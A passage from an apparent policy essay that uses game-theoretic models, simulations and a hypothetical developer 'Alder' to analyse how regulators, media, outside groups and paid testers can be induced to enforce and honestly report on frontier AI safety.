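The more promising remedy is conditional trust. Suppose users know each regulator's reputation and adopt a system only if its regulator enforces. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its funding. When all users behave this way and all developers are safe, enforcement pays as long as

*R* > *k*.

Unlike the reward, this funding continues when nobody breaks the rules. Safe development can therefore last if the penalty also exceeds the cost of safety. In the simulations with *R* at 4 and *k* at 0.5, safe development survived whether unsafe systems were harmful or just less useful.

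When Alalawi and colleagues raised *k* to 5, above the regulator's funding, trust, enforcement and safety never emerged if unsafe systems were harmful. If unsafe systems were merely less useful, some safe development appeared, but only as part of a cycle and only when the reward was high. In some of these runs, conditional trust made users worse off because they refused unsafe systems that would still have benefited them.

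Safe development can also fail to start, because a small group of careful users would not be enough to make it worthwhile for developers. If *x* is the share of users who trust conditionally and *z* is the share of regulators that enforce, a developer gains from being safe only when *xz* > *c* / *F*. With these numbers, *c* / *F* is one-third. If half of users trust conditionally and half of regulators enforce, *xz* is only a quarter, and developers keep cutting safety.

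Alalawi and colleagues recommend subsidies and public investment to lower the cost of good regulation. They also want a register that matches evaluations to particular AI models, and evaluators who state in advance which experiments they will run. These measures would help users tell good regulators from bad ones, which the paper's model assumes they can already do without effort. But a hospital buying Alder-3 may not know whether Alder's tester spent eight weeks or two testing it.

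### Commentators and the media

Someone therefore has to find out and tell users. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population of commentators, including journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can pay to investigate and give a correct recommendation, or save the money and guess. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation and a wrong one damages it. If guesses are wrong half the time and all users follow the advice, a commentator does better by investigating when the reputational gain and loss add up to more than twice the cost. For an investigation that costs 5, they must add up to more than 10.

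The effect of inspection depends on whether commentators investigate developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users reject unsafe systems, so developers must make safe systems to sell anything. Regulators then have little left to do and stop enforcing, and the commentators in effect replace them. If commentators investigate regulators instead, they supply the reputations that conditional trust requires, but safe development still depends on the regulators. Safe development then survives over a wide range of parameter values and tends to fail when enforcement costs more than the funding it protects.

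The model overstates how easily commentators could sustain their work in practice. It assumes that a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, even when every developer is safe. Real commentators would soon notice that all the systems were safe and could recommend everything without investigating. They would be tempted to skip investigations, as an inspector would be if developers always complied.

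Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, let the users get complacent instead. Their model has no regulator. Users can always adopt, never adopt, pay for good media that judge developers correctly with probability *a*, or follow free media that are no better than a coin toss. If everyone follows the good media, a safe developer makes a sale with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *a*. Safety then pays when

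(2*a* − 1)*B* > *c*.

With 90 percent accuracy and sales worth 0.4, safety has to cost less than 0.32. In the simulations, where not everyone follows good media, cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or when the media charged more than about 0.35.

Once good media had helped make most developers safe, users stopped paying for information and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then exploited them until good media became worth paying for again. Whether this cycle took hold could depend on the starting point. In one example, starting with 50 percent safe developers led to continuing cycles, while starting with 45 percent led to a collapse in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 percent ended in collapse. When they simulated smaller populations whose members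 sometimes tried a new strategy at random, the populations could escape the collapse.

Publicity has changed what companies do in some cases. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one recommended putting glue on pizza, and that OpenAI dropped contract clauses restricting criticism by former employees after an investigation by the news site Vox. But anyone could see that the pizza answer was wrong, whereas a journalist could not easily discover that Alder-3's biological safeguard fails in one in twenty determined attempts. The paper's model also covers only harm to the user. A customer who wants to misuse Alder-3 would prefer the unsafe version, so a public warning might even attract them.

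### Language models as players

In two of these projects, the researchers also had language models play the games. They told each model its role and the payoffs for every combination of choices, then asked it to choose between Option A and Option B. The neutral labels kept words such as "trust" from influencing the answer. All players in a game were copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large, and they could not communicate.

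In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, conditional trust had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In single-round games with GPT-4o, it led to more adoption, safer development and more enforcement, including in some cases where the evolutionary model predicts failure. Mistral Large often chose trust, safety and enforcement when trust was unconditional, but when trust was conditional, users did not adopt AI, developers were unsafe and regulators were lax.

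The researchers also ran ten-round games where players could see earlier choices. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while with Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. Giving the players personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user, mostly produced pessimistic outcomes with conditional trust.

In Balabanova and colleagues' games, both the commentators who could investigate developers and those who could investigate regulators did so when the reputational benefit was high enough. Regulators mostly cut corners. Developers usually acted safely when commentators investigated them, but less often when commentators investigated the regulators.

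These experiments provide little evidence of how companies or officials would behave. If changing the model reverses the effect of conditional trust, the effect may come from the model's training rather than from the incentives. Both models are also old. The results are more relevant to governments that might want AI agents to help with regulatory decisions, since the choice of AI supplier could change those decisions.

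### Giving an outside group the regulator's powers

A commentator can warn the public but cannot demand documents or take a company to court. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving an outside group those powers. They argued that regulators and companies that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, which often produces better results than constant litigation. But the familiarity and official discretion that allow cooperation also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator. A government could prevent capture by rotating officials or removing their discretion, but it would lose much of the cooperation.

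Their solution, tripartism, brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group gets access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same legal standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Unlike the intermediaries in the RIT model, who help a regulator put its rules into effect, the group can act against the regulator's wishes.

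The inspection game illustrates why this might work. Suppose an agency has agreed to ignore Alder's violation, which saves Alder 10. If the outside group has a chance *g* of discovering the violation and winning a fine of 50, Alder's expected loss is 50*g*. Once *g* exceeds 20 percent, cutting safety is unprofitable even if Alder pays nothing for the agency's silence, so Alder has little to gain from capturing the agency.

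A group needs all three powers to do this. It will rarely find a violation without the regulator's information, and if it finds one but lacks standing, it has to ask the captured agency to act. Taking part in the negotiations lets it object to a bad deal before the company has built its product around the terms.

Alder could also try to capture the group by funding its research, hiring its experts or offering it privileged access in return for discretion. A small charity with one large donor could be easier to win over than an agency. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that other groups could compete to replace one that had grown too friendly with industry. They also recognised the opposite danger, that a group could be so zealous that it destroys useful cooperation.

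Several groups may be safer than one. If three groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of catching Alder, the chance that at least one catches it is about 27 percent, which is enough to deter Alder in this example. But if all three rely on the same donors and read the same summary from Alder, they will probably miss the same things, and the combined chance will be closer to 10 percent.

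Tripartism would be hard to apply fully to frontier AI, because the secrecy that complicates private testing would also keep a campaigning group from seeing all of a regulator's files. Experts with security clearances could see more, but they would depend on the state for their access. The regulator could much more easily grant full access on less sensitive matters, such as whether Alder reports incidents on time.

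### Firms that learn the rules

Even a vigilant inspector can check the wrong thing if companies know exactly what the inspection covers. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) studied this with simulated markets of 80 firms. The firms could choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rules required to openly breaking them. They learned by trial and error which strategies were profitable and sometimes copied successful competitors. A regulator set a limit on risky conduct and audited some of the firms.

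The simulation mainly compared vague rules with precise, machine-readable ones that stayed fixed. With precise rules, firms could find the legal limit more easily and copy one another's tricks faster. The simulation tracked the share of firms just inside the limit, both in their actual conduct and in the scores the regulator saw. Tracking both matters because more accurate measurement can make firms appear to cluster at the limit when their conduct has not changed.

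| Regime | Firms just inside the limit (actual conduct) | Firms just inside the limit (regulator's scores) | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 28.1% | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed rules | 41.1% | 40.3% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules, regularly updated | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules with measures against gaming | 38.0% | 37.3% | 0.177 |

Precise rules changed the scores more than they changed firms' conduct, but the conduct also got worse. Regular rule updates reduced harm a little but did not reliably move firms away from the limit, because firms looked for the new one. In another variant, the regulator learned by trial and error, as the firms did. The regulator reduced harm to 0.183 but changed the rules far more often.

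The measures against gaming were partly random audits and a check on outcomes, which triggered a review when a firm's conduct appeared to be causing harm. Together, they did not require more audits on average. In a smaller set of runs, removing only the check on outcomes raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing only the randomness raised it to 0.179. Replacing both measures with a higher chance of an audit, 16 percent instead of 12, left harm at 0.196. Firms kept gaming the rules in all of these runs. Even with both measures, about 80 percent of firms used strategies close to or beyond the limit, compared with 87 percent under precise, fixed rules.

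A fixed and public test of Alder-3 would encourage similar behaviour. If the model must refuse 95 percent of a known list of dangerous questions, the easiest way for Alder to pass is to train the model on that list. The model might still answer the same questions when they are worded differently. Keeping the questions secret, as Scale AI does with its chemistry test, makes this harder. So does choosing at random which safeguards to examine. He warns that randomness should decide what an inspector examines but should not create secret law, so Alder would still need to know what standard it has to meet.

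The check on outcomes is harder to apply outside the simulation, where it worked because harmful conduct produced a visible, if noisy, signal. Complaints and incident reports might provide a similar signal for fraud or harmful medical advice. Frontier AI disasters should be too rare to provide one, so officials have to rely on the tests that companies are learning to pass.

The simulation shows that gaming can arise under certain assumptions, but not how common it is. Its costs, profits and harms for the seven strategies are assumed, not estimated from a real industry. The "precise" setting also combined several changes, including faster imitation. When only the regulator's measurements became more accurate, 37.6 percent of firms were just inside the limit, far fewer than with the full set of changes.

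### Assumed payoffs and a small number of developers

The researchers chose the payoffs in all these games, and some conclusions depend on those choices more than others do. In Alalawi and colleagues' baseline, regulators cut corners whenever enforcement costs anything, so the exact numbers don't matter. But the success of conditional trust depends on whether a regulator's funding exceeds its costs, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI. The thresholds for media costs and the share of starting points that collapse also depend on the chosen payoffs.

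Even the baseline model assumes that regulators care only about money. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted people who could earn more elsewhere, and at least some of them presumably care about finding dangerous AI systems. A regulator with such staff might enforce the rules when the model predicts that it would not. The model might also predict enforcement that doesn't happen, since its payoffs leave out political pressure to approve a national champion.

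Other assumptions fit poorly because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Evolutionary games work best with large populations in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation and one member's choice has little effect. A country may have a single AI regulator with no peers to copy. If one of five developers abandons a safety measure, its choice may determine what the other four do. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture this kind of race and leaves out companies that relocate to escape strict rules.

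Users may also have less power than they have in the models. A hospital that distrusts Alder may have only two or three alternatives, all with similar problems. Many people will use Alder-3 through another company's product without choosing to trust Alder, and that company has safety duties of its own. Governments that buy from a developer or depend on it for defence may be reluctant to refuse to buy from it or to impose a ruinous fine.

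When there are only a few developers, inspectors can examine every major release instead of inspecting at random. This deters Alder from cutting safety if the expected fine *dF* exceeds what Alder saves. With the original numbers, the expected fine is half of 50, or 25, and Alder saves only 10. But suppose a race with rivals makes a few weeks' delay so costly that Alder saves 30 by cutting safety. Inspecting every release would then no longer deter it unless the government raised the fine above 60 or the inspector found more than 60 percent of violations.

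## How to pay testers for careful and truthful work

A tester's detection rate depends partly on how hard the tester looks. Testing a frontier model well takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing, and a report of no violations can look much the same whether the testing was cheap or expensive. A tester that finds a violation may also have reasons not to report it. *Both eyes open*, the game-theoretic study of private AI regulators, is mainly about getting testers to look hard, while the economist Jean Tirole's work on collusion is about getting them to report what they find. The two seem to give governments opposite advice on whether to pay testers for finding violations.

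### A race between developers

In the model, each tester first chooses whether to do high-quality or low-quality work. In the main examples, a high-quality tester has a detection rate of 60 percent and a low-quality tester never finds anything. Careful work costs more than developers will pay, so a high-quality tester makes a net loss of 1 before any government payment, while a low-quality tester breaks even. Developers see which kind of tester they have before deciding whether to be safe, but the government cannot tell. This is plausible, because Alder's engineers would soon notice whether a tester was attacking the model's safeguards or running an old list of questions, while an official might see only the final report.

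Developers compete in pairs to be first to market with a new AI capability. The prize is worth 100 per period when spread over the time that safe development takes. Two safe developers have an equal chance of winning, so each expects 50, minus 1 for the cost of safety. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast and beats a safe one, but it may cause a disaster and lose the prize. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. An unsafe developer racing a safe one then expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100, or 60, if there is no effective tester. If a tester catches the unsafe developer, the tester or the government slows it to half the safe speed, and it wins one race in three against a safe rival.

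The paper's formulas give these payoffs for Alder:

| Alder | Rival | Low-quality tester | High-quality tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25 |

The third row includes a factor of *s* that the printed formula omits but the paper's other results need. Without this factor, the 60 would be 40 and the 44 would be 36, but developers would still tend to become unsafe under low-quality testers and safe under high-quality ones.

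With a low-quality tester, Alder does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so each ends up with 30 instead of 49. A high-quality tester makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does, so the outcome of the race depends on the tester's quality.

The model calls the range of risks in which this conflict arises the dilemma zone. Leaving aside the small cost of safety, two developers are better off if both are safe when

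risk > 1 − 1/*s*.

Without an effective tester, however, they learn to be safe only when

risk > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The second threshold comes from comparing safe and unsafe conduct against a rival that is equally likely to choose either. For *s* = 1.5, the dilemma zone covers risks from 33 to 78 percent. Both inequalities are reversed in the paper, but its own example, with a risk of 60 percent, lies in the zone only if they are written as they are here.

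### Adversarial incentives

The government can encourage careful testing by paying a tester an amount *g* for each unsafe developer it catches, which the paper calls an adversarial incentive. This seems economical because the government pays only for results. Under the alternative, a vigilant incentive, every tester receives *g* but must return it if the government finds that the tester missed unsafe conduct it should have detected.

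The next table shows what a tester earns under each rule when *g* is 1.2, including the loss of 1 from high-quality work. "Conditional" developers are safe only if they face a high-quality tester.

| Developers | Adversarial, high-quality | Adversarial, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
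| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the adversarial rule, low-quality work pays better in every row. Raising the reward to 2 helps only briefly. It makes careful testing worthwhile when developers are unsafe, because a high-quality tester then expects to earn 0.6 × 2 − 1, or 0.2. But the reward undermines itself, as it did for the regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Once careful testers deter violations, they catch nobody and lose 1 on each engagement, so they stop investing and unsafe conduct returns.

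A tester that thinks ahead won't invest even once, because high-quality work leads to safe developers and a loss of 1, while low-quality work leads to unsafe developers and no loss. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, too, no tester invests in the long run, and developers in the dilemma zone remain unsafe.

The researchers give other reasons to avoid adversarial incentives. Testers could exaggerate or invent violations, especially when developers have become safe and real violations are scarce. Developers would also have more reason to treat testers as enemies, which could make it harder for their own staff to advocate for safety. A reputation system can have the same effect without any bounty. If testers win contracts mainly by publishing alarming discoveries, a tester whose presence kept Alder honest will look less impressive than one that explained a disaster after it happened.

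Companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software, apparently with good results. But a company that runs such a bug bounty programme wants to find the flaws, and usually only has to fix them. The researchers expect problems if a regulator punishes developers for what testers find through a bounty programme, because developers would then have a reason to adapt their behaviour to the search.

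### Vigilant incentives

Vigilant incentives reward deterrence, so a tester can earn its fee in a year when it finds nothing. Suppose developers are conditional, meaning they follow the rules only when the tester is high-quality. A high-quality tester then keeps the incentive *g* and earns *g* − 1. A low-quality tester misses the resulting violations, has to return *g*, and earns 0. High-quality work is therefore more profitable when *g* exceeds 1, the difference in profit between the two kinds of tester without the incentive.

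This result depends on the government discovering every miss. A simplified version of the model makes the assumption visible. Suppose the government discovers a missed violation with probability *m*. A low-quality tester now keeps its payment with probability 1 − *m*, so it earns (1 − *m*)*g* on average. High-quality work pays better when

*g* − 1 > (1 − *m*)*g*, that is, when *gm* > 1.

If *g* is 2 and *m* is 0.4, a tester earns 1 for high-quality work and 1.2 for low-quality work, so testers will do low-quality work. If *m* rises to 0.6, high-quality work still earns 1 but low-quality work earns only 0.8, so testers will switch to high-quality work. The government has achieved this by getting better at noticing mistakes, without raising testers' pay.

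The simplification is consistent with the paper's own payoffs, under which *g* must exceed 1/(1 − *p*²), where *p* is the low-quality tester's detection rate. When *p* is 0, this becomes *g* > 1, the same as *gm* > 1 when *m* is 1. If low-quality testers sometimes catch violations, the government has to pay more because those testers have fewer misses to be punished for. At a detection rate of 50 percent, the paper's threshold rises from 1 to 1.33, and careful testing also adds less safety for the money.

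Both versions assume that high-quality testing deters developers from being unsafe. The table shows what happens when it doesn't. If developers are unsafe regardless, a high-quality tester often loses its payment and ends up worse off than a low-quality one. If developers are safe regardless, a low-quality tester keeps the full 1.2 because there is nothing unsafe to miss.

The second of these cases explains why vigilant incentives don't eliminate unsafe conduct in the simulations. While all testers are high-quality, conditional developers and always-safe developers behave the same way and earn the same amount, so the population can drift towards always-safe developers. Once most developers are always safe, testers can save money by becoming careless. Some developers then discover that testers no longer catch unsafe conduct. Recovery is slow because a lone high-quality tester among unsafe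 developers makes a loss until developers start responding to careful testing again.

### Safety, over-regulation and the size of the payment

Vigilant incentives still reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, where many testers chose high-quality work. Outside the zone, the incentives did slight harm because testers sometimes slowed down developers whose risks were worth taking in the model. The researchers call this over-regulation.

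A higher detection rate is not always better in the model. With the other values fixed, a rate of about 60 percent brought developers' choices closest to society's preference as defined in the model. At much higher rates, developers chose safety even where society's preference was speed. A payment slightly above 1 worked best for a similar reason. Below 1, high-quality testers disappeared, while very large payments kept them punishing developers they could not deter.

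But the baseline model measures society's interests in a strange way. It adds up the developers' payoffs, so a disaster counts only as the loss of the prize. If cutting corners makes development four times as fast, the model treats unsafe development as better for society at any risk of disaster below 75 percent. Hardly any government would accept a 70 percent chance of disaster in exchange for that speed. The researchers also tried versions where a disaster hurts every developer or harms outsiders. In a version where the harm to outsiders was large, for instance 20 percent of the benefit to society of getting the technology as soon as possible, testing improved welfare much more and over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

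In the paper's comparison with direct government regulation, a government regulator with the same detection rate of 60 percent reduced risk more than private testers did. It never became complacent, and unsafe conduct disappeared from the dilemma zone. Private testers produced higher overall welfare only because they over-regulated less. They gave up careful testing where it could not deter developers, while the government continued. The comparison assumes that officials cannot adjust their effort to the risk, which real agencies often do. If disasters mainly hurt outsiders, over-regulation matters less, and so does the private testers' advantage. The model thus gives little support for delegating the most dangerous tests to private testers.

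Market concentration also weakens the case. With 10 developers instead of 50, behaviour became more erratic, and fewer testers did high-quality work in the dilemma zone, where it was needed most. Frontier AI has even fewer developers. Cutting the number of testers from 50 to 10 made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between testers, which the researchers expect would make a small testing market worse.

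The paper also warns against mixing the two payment rules. High-quality testing collapsed when a fifth of the incentive was adversarial, while a tenth did little damage. The budget may explain much of this difference. The total was 1.2 in both cases, so a one-fifth adversarial share left a vigilant payment of only 0.96, below the threshold of 1, while a one-tenth share left 1.08. A government with a larger budget might be able to add a modest bounty without losing its careful testers, which would be useful when collusion is possible.

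### When misses are rare or catastrophic

The scheme works only if the government can find out what its testers missed. For ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, it can wait for complaints and accidents. People who use an AI system every day may supply more of this information than the models allow for. According to *Trust or Check?* (2026), earlier evolutionary models of AI governance treated users and developers as meeting only once, and *Both eyes open* leaves users out.

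Relying on accidents to expose careless testing works badly when accidents are rare. Suppose a missed weakness in Alder-3's biological safeguard has a 1 percent chance of causing a visible accident while the tester's payment is still recoverable, and the government has no other way to discover it. Then *m* is 0.01, and the payment has to exceed 100 times the extra cost of careful testing. If careful work costs an extra $1 million, the government would have to offer more than $100 million per engagement. Careless testers would still keep the money 99 times out of 100, and the government would recover it in the remaining case only after the accident that the payment was meant to prevent.

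The government therefore has to discover misses before anyone gets hurt, which it could do by repeating some of the tests. If it repeats one in ten and its own team has a detection rate of 60 percent, *m* is 0.06 and the payment has to exceed about 17. Repeating every test would lower that minimum to about 1.7, but a government that could do so would have little need for private testers.

Planted weaknesses are more promising. If officials secretly add a weakness to one model in five, and careless testers always miss it, *m* is at least 0.2 and a payment of just over 5 is enough. Planting also counters complacency, because even a perfectly safe developer's model may contain something to find. But a tester could become expert at spotting the kinds of weakness officials know how to create and still miss a new kind. *Both eyes open* raises a related concern that judging testers by how well they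 spot small deviations from safety norms works only if the methods that find small problems overlap with those that would find dangerous ones.

### Paying a tester to keep quiet

So far, we have assumed that testers report everything they find. Tirole (1985) dropped this assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. He studied a principal who relies on a supervisor to watch an agent, as when a buyer has an auditor examine a company before a takeover. Here, the government is the principal, the tester is the supervisor and Alder is the agent.

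If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed fee, and the supervisor has no reason to lie. A fixed fee is not enough if the two can exchange hidden favours. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrived. If the principal ties anyone's pay to the report, the engineer and the worker can agree to under-report faults and share the gain. The reports are then worthless, and the principal gains nothing by hiring the engineer. The supervisor becomes useful again if the principal can later observe something related to the true quality and base the supervisor's pay on it. A vigilant incentive works in much the same way, using discovered misses as the later signal.

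Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later applied the idea to regulators. In their model, as the Nobel Prize (2014) committee describes it, an agency sometimes obtains verifiable evidence that a company's costs are low. The company wants to hide this, because it earns more while its overseers believe that its costs are high. It can offer the agency up to the amount it would lose, perhaps as a well-paid job instead of cash. To prevent this, the higher authority can pay the agency a reward *w* for revealing the evidence. If *b* is the company's best offer, the agency reports truthfully only when

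*w* > *b*.

Suppose the tester has found that Alder-3's safeguard fails, and reporting this would delay the release and cost Alder 30. Alder would spend up to 30 to keep the tester quiet. It could do so legally by offering a larger contract next year or hinting that a critical report would mean no contract at all. If Alder can deliver favours worth 30 to the tester, a reward of 20 won't produce an honest report. With billions at stake in a race for the market, the necessary reward could be enormous.

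A cheaper remedy may be to reduce what a company gains by hiding a fault. Laffont and Tirole found that the authority may want to change the company's contract so that the company gains less from hiding its costs, even though this also weakens its incentive to become more efficient. A government could similarly give Alder two weeks to repair a fault that Alder reports or accepts promptly, instead of banning the model for a year. Alder would then have less reason to buy silence, but also less reason to avoid the fault in the first place.

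The type of evidence affects how costly collusion is. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) found that in one simple model of monitored effort, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that the supervisor can hide but not fake. A recorded attack that repeatedly gets past Alder-3's safeguard comes close to hard information. A report of no findings is much softer evidence, and the tester could have deleted a finding.

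### Using penalties against carelessness and collusion

*Both eyes open* advises governments not to pay testers mainly for catching violations, while Tirole's condition requires that an incriminating report be worth more to the tester than silence. These conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. Before testing, the tester decides how much effort to make. A bounty gives it little reason to make any if careful testing would deter violations, since there would then be few to catch. After finding a violation, the tester decides whether to report it. That decision depends on how much more the tester earns by reporting the violation than by hiding it, and a government can widen that gap by making concealment less profitable instead of paying more for reports.

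Suppose a tester that misses or hides a violation loses its payment *g* and also pays a penalty *L* if the government finds out. The penalty might be a fine, the loss of a licence or damages to the people harmed. The expected loss is *m*(*g* + *L*), and three conditions follow:

- Careful testing pays when *m*(*g* + *L*) > 1.
- Reporting a violation pays when *m*(*g* + *L*) > *b*.
- Refusing a bribe not to look pays when *m*(*g* + *L*) > 1 + *b*.

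The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a tester that agrees not to look receives the favour and saves the cost of careful work. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this kind of deal to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Tests of frontier models are expensive and often find nothing, so governments probably can't ignore it.

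The table shows the penalty each condition requires when *g* is 2 and Alder's best inducement is worth 3 to the tester. The numbers are invented.

| Chance of discovery *m* | Penalty for careful work | Penalty for honest reporting | Penalty for refusing not to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | Above 3 | Above 4.7 |
| 40% | Above 0.5 | Above 5.5 | Above 8 |
| 10% | Above 8 | Above 28 | Above 38 |
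| 1% | Above 98 | Above 298 | Above 398 |

At a 60 percent chance of discovery, the payment alone makes testers careful but not honest. Adding a penalty of 5 makes them both. At a 1 percent chance, the penalty has to be about 200 times the payment, which a nonprofit with twenty staff could never pay. Such a tester is judgment-proof, meaning that raising the penalty beyond everything it owns does not deter it further. The government would have to raise the chance of discovery or reduce what Alder gains from silence.

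Penalties can also drive away careful testers. In the bottom-right case of any row, the expected loss per undetected violation is just over 4, while a careful tester earns 1 per engagement after its costs. Such a tester does better to leave the market if it honestly misses a violation in more than about one engagement in four and the government punishes those misses in the same way. *Both eyes open* found that a high enough penalty can eliminate low-quality testing except where risks are very low, but warns that nobody may take part if careful testers also face large fines. The penalty should therefore spare a tester that did everything it could and was open about its uncertainty. Officials could judge this more easily if testers had to keep complete records of their attempts, which would also make it riskier to hide a finding.

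All these calculations assume that testers are purely selfish. The Nobel Prize committee notes that Tirole later studied people who also want to do the right thing. Ideally, a principal would control selfish people tightly and leave public-spirited ones free to use their judgement, but it may not know which kind it has hired. The committee considers this problem especially serious when a decision's consequences appear only in the longer run, as when a tester approves a model whose dangers nobody has yet seen. Public-spirited testers may need less of a threat than the table suggests, and they might leave for better-paid jobs if the threat is heavy.

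## Who chooses and funds the tester

The payment rules in the last section assume that a government pays testers and can punish them, but most private AI testing works differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. This describes the private market fairly, though it overlooks state bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer that can choose and drop its tester can influence the report without offering anything that looks like a bribe.

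### Influence without bribery

Suppose a testing firm earns $5 million a year, $2 million of it from Alder, an AI developer. Its staff find that Alder-3's biological safeguard fails in one in twenty determined attempts to get past it. They could truthfully write that the safeguard "fails under sustained attack" or that it "resists 95 percent of attacks". The firm's director knows that Alder will choose a tester again in the spring, so the firm has a reason to use the milder wording even if nobody at Alder asks for it.

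Testers can become more lenient as a group even if none of them thinks about winning the next contract. If developers rehire the firms whose reports caused them the least trouble, those firms grow and train new testers, while stricter firms shrink. After some years, most of the remaining testers may sincerely believe that the leading models are safe enough.

The pressure on the firm increases if it also advises Alder on repairing the safeguard, because the advice may bring in more money than the test. The firm would also be assessing repairs it had advised on the next time it tested the model.

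Individual testers can have a stake in the result too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some skilled testers come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. If a former Alder engineer holds $2 million in shares and a bad report would cut their value by 5 percent, writing it would cost the engineer $100,000. Other testers may hope to work for Alder later, and a disclosure rule that reveals shares can't reveal that hope.

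*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by some psychologists suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, banning gifts and secret payments would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Shopping for a favourable verdict

A developer can also get a biased verdict from honest testers by hiring several and publishing only the best result. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models this effect in credit ratings. Each rating agency honestly reports its estimate, which contains some error, and the company selling a bond publishes the most favourable of several estimates. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though each agency's estimates are unbiased.

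Suppose that Alder-3's safeguard really fails in 6 percent of attacks and that a pass requires an estimate below 5 percent. Each tester is equally likely to estimate 4, 6 or 8 percent, so its estimates are right on average. If Alder consults *n* independent testers, the chance that at least one gives it a pass is

1 − (2/3)^*n*.

The last column of the table shows how strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe. It assumes that half of all models are like Alder-3 and the other half are safe models with a true failure rate of 4 percent and estimates of 2, 4 or 6 percent.

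| Testers consulted | Average published failure rate for Alder-3 | Chance that Alder-3 gets a pass | Chance that a model with a pass is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 56% | 62% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 87% | 53% |

With three testers, the average published estimate falls below the limit, although the true rate is above it. With five, a reader learns almost nothing from a pass, since half of all models are safe anyway. A hospital that knew how many testers Alder had consulted could discount the result correctly. If it sees one report and assumes Alder consulted only one tester, it will trust the model too much.

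Shopping for a tester helps a developer only if testers disagree. If the estimates were 5.5, 6 and 6.5 percent, Alder-3 would fail no matter how many testers Alder hired. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expected more shopping for complicated assets, on which honest rating agencies differ more. Frontier models are complicated in the same sense, because testers use different attacks and have no agreed way to combine the results.

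Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro dropped the assumption of honesty in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). Their agencies can inflate a rating to win business, but risk their reputation if the investment then fails. In simplified form, inflating pays when

*f* > *hR*,

where *f* is the fee that an honest report would lose, *h* is the chance that events expose the inflated report, and *R* is the future business that exposure would cost. If *f* is 1 and *R* is 10, the agency stays honest only when *h* is above 10 percent. Bolton and colleagues found that inflation is more likely in booms, when failures are rare, and when many investors take ratings at face value. They also found that competition can make the market work less well, because it gives the seller somewhere else to go. All of this is bad news for AI testing, where investment is booming and the worst failures should be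 rare.

The two models lead to different partial remedies. One is to pay the agency before it reaches a verdict, which makes *f* zero for the current job. In 2008, New York's attorney general secured an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. But a seller can still take its next bond to another agency or hide a rating it dislikes. Publishing every rating, or at least a list of every agency asked for one, would stop sellers from hiding ratings.

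Some evidence from credit ratings fits the theory. Strobl and Xia (2011), as described by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This is suggestive, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their ratings, a problem that an experiment avoids.

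### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. The auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its findings to the factory and to the state pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

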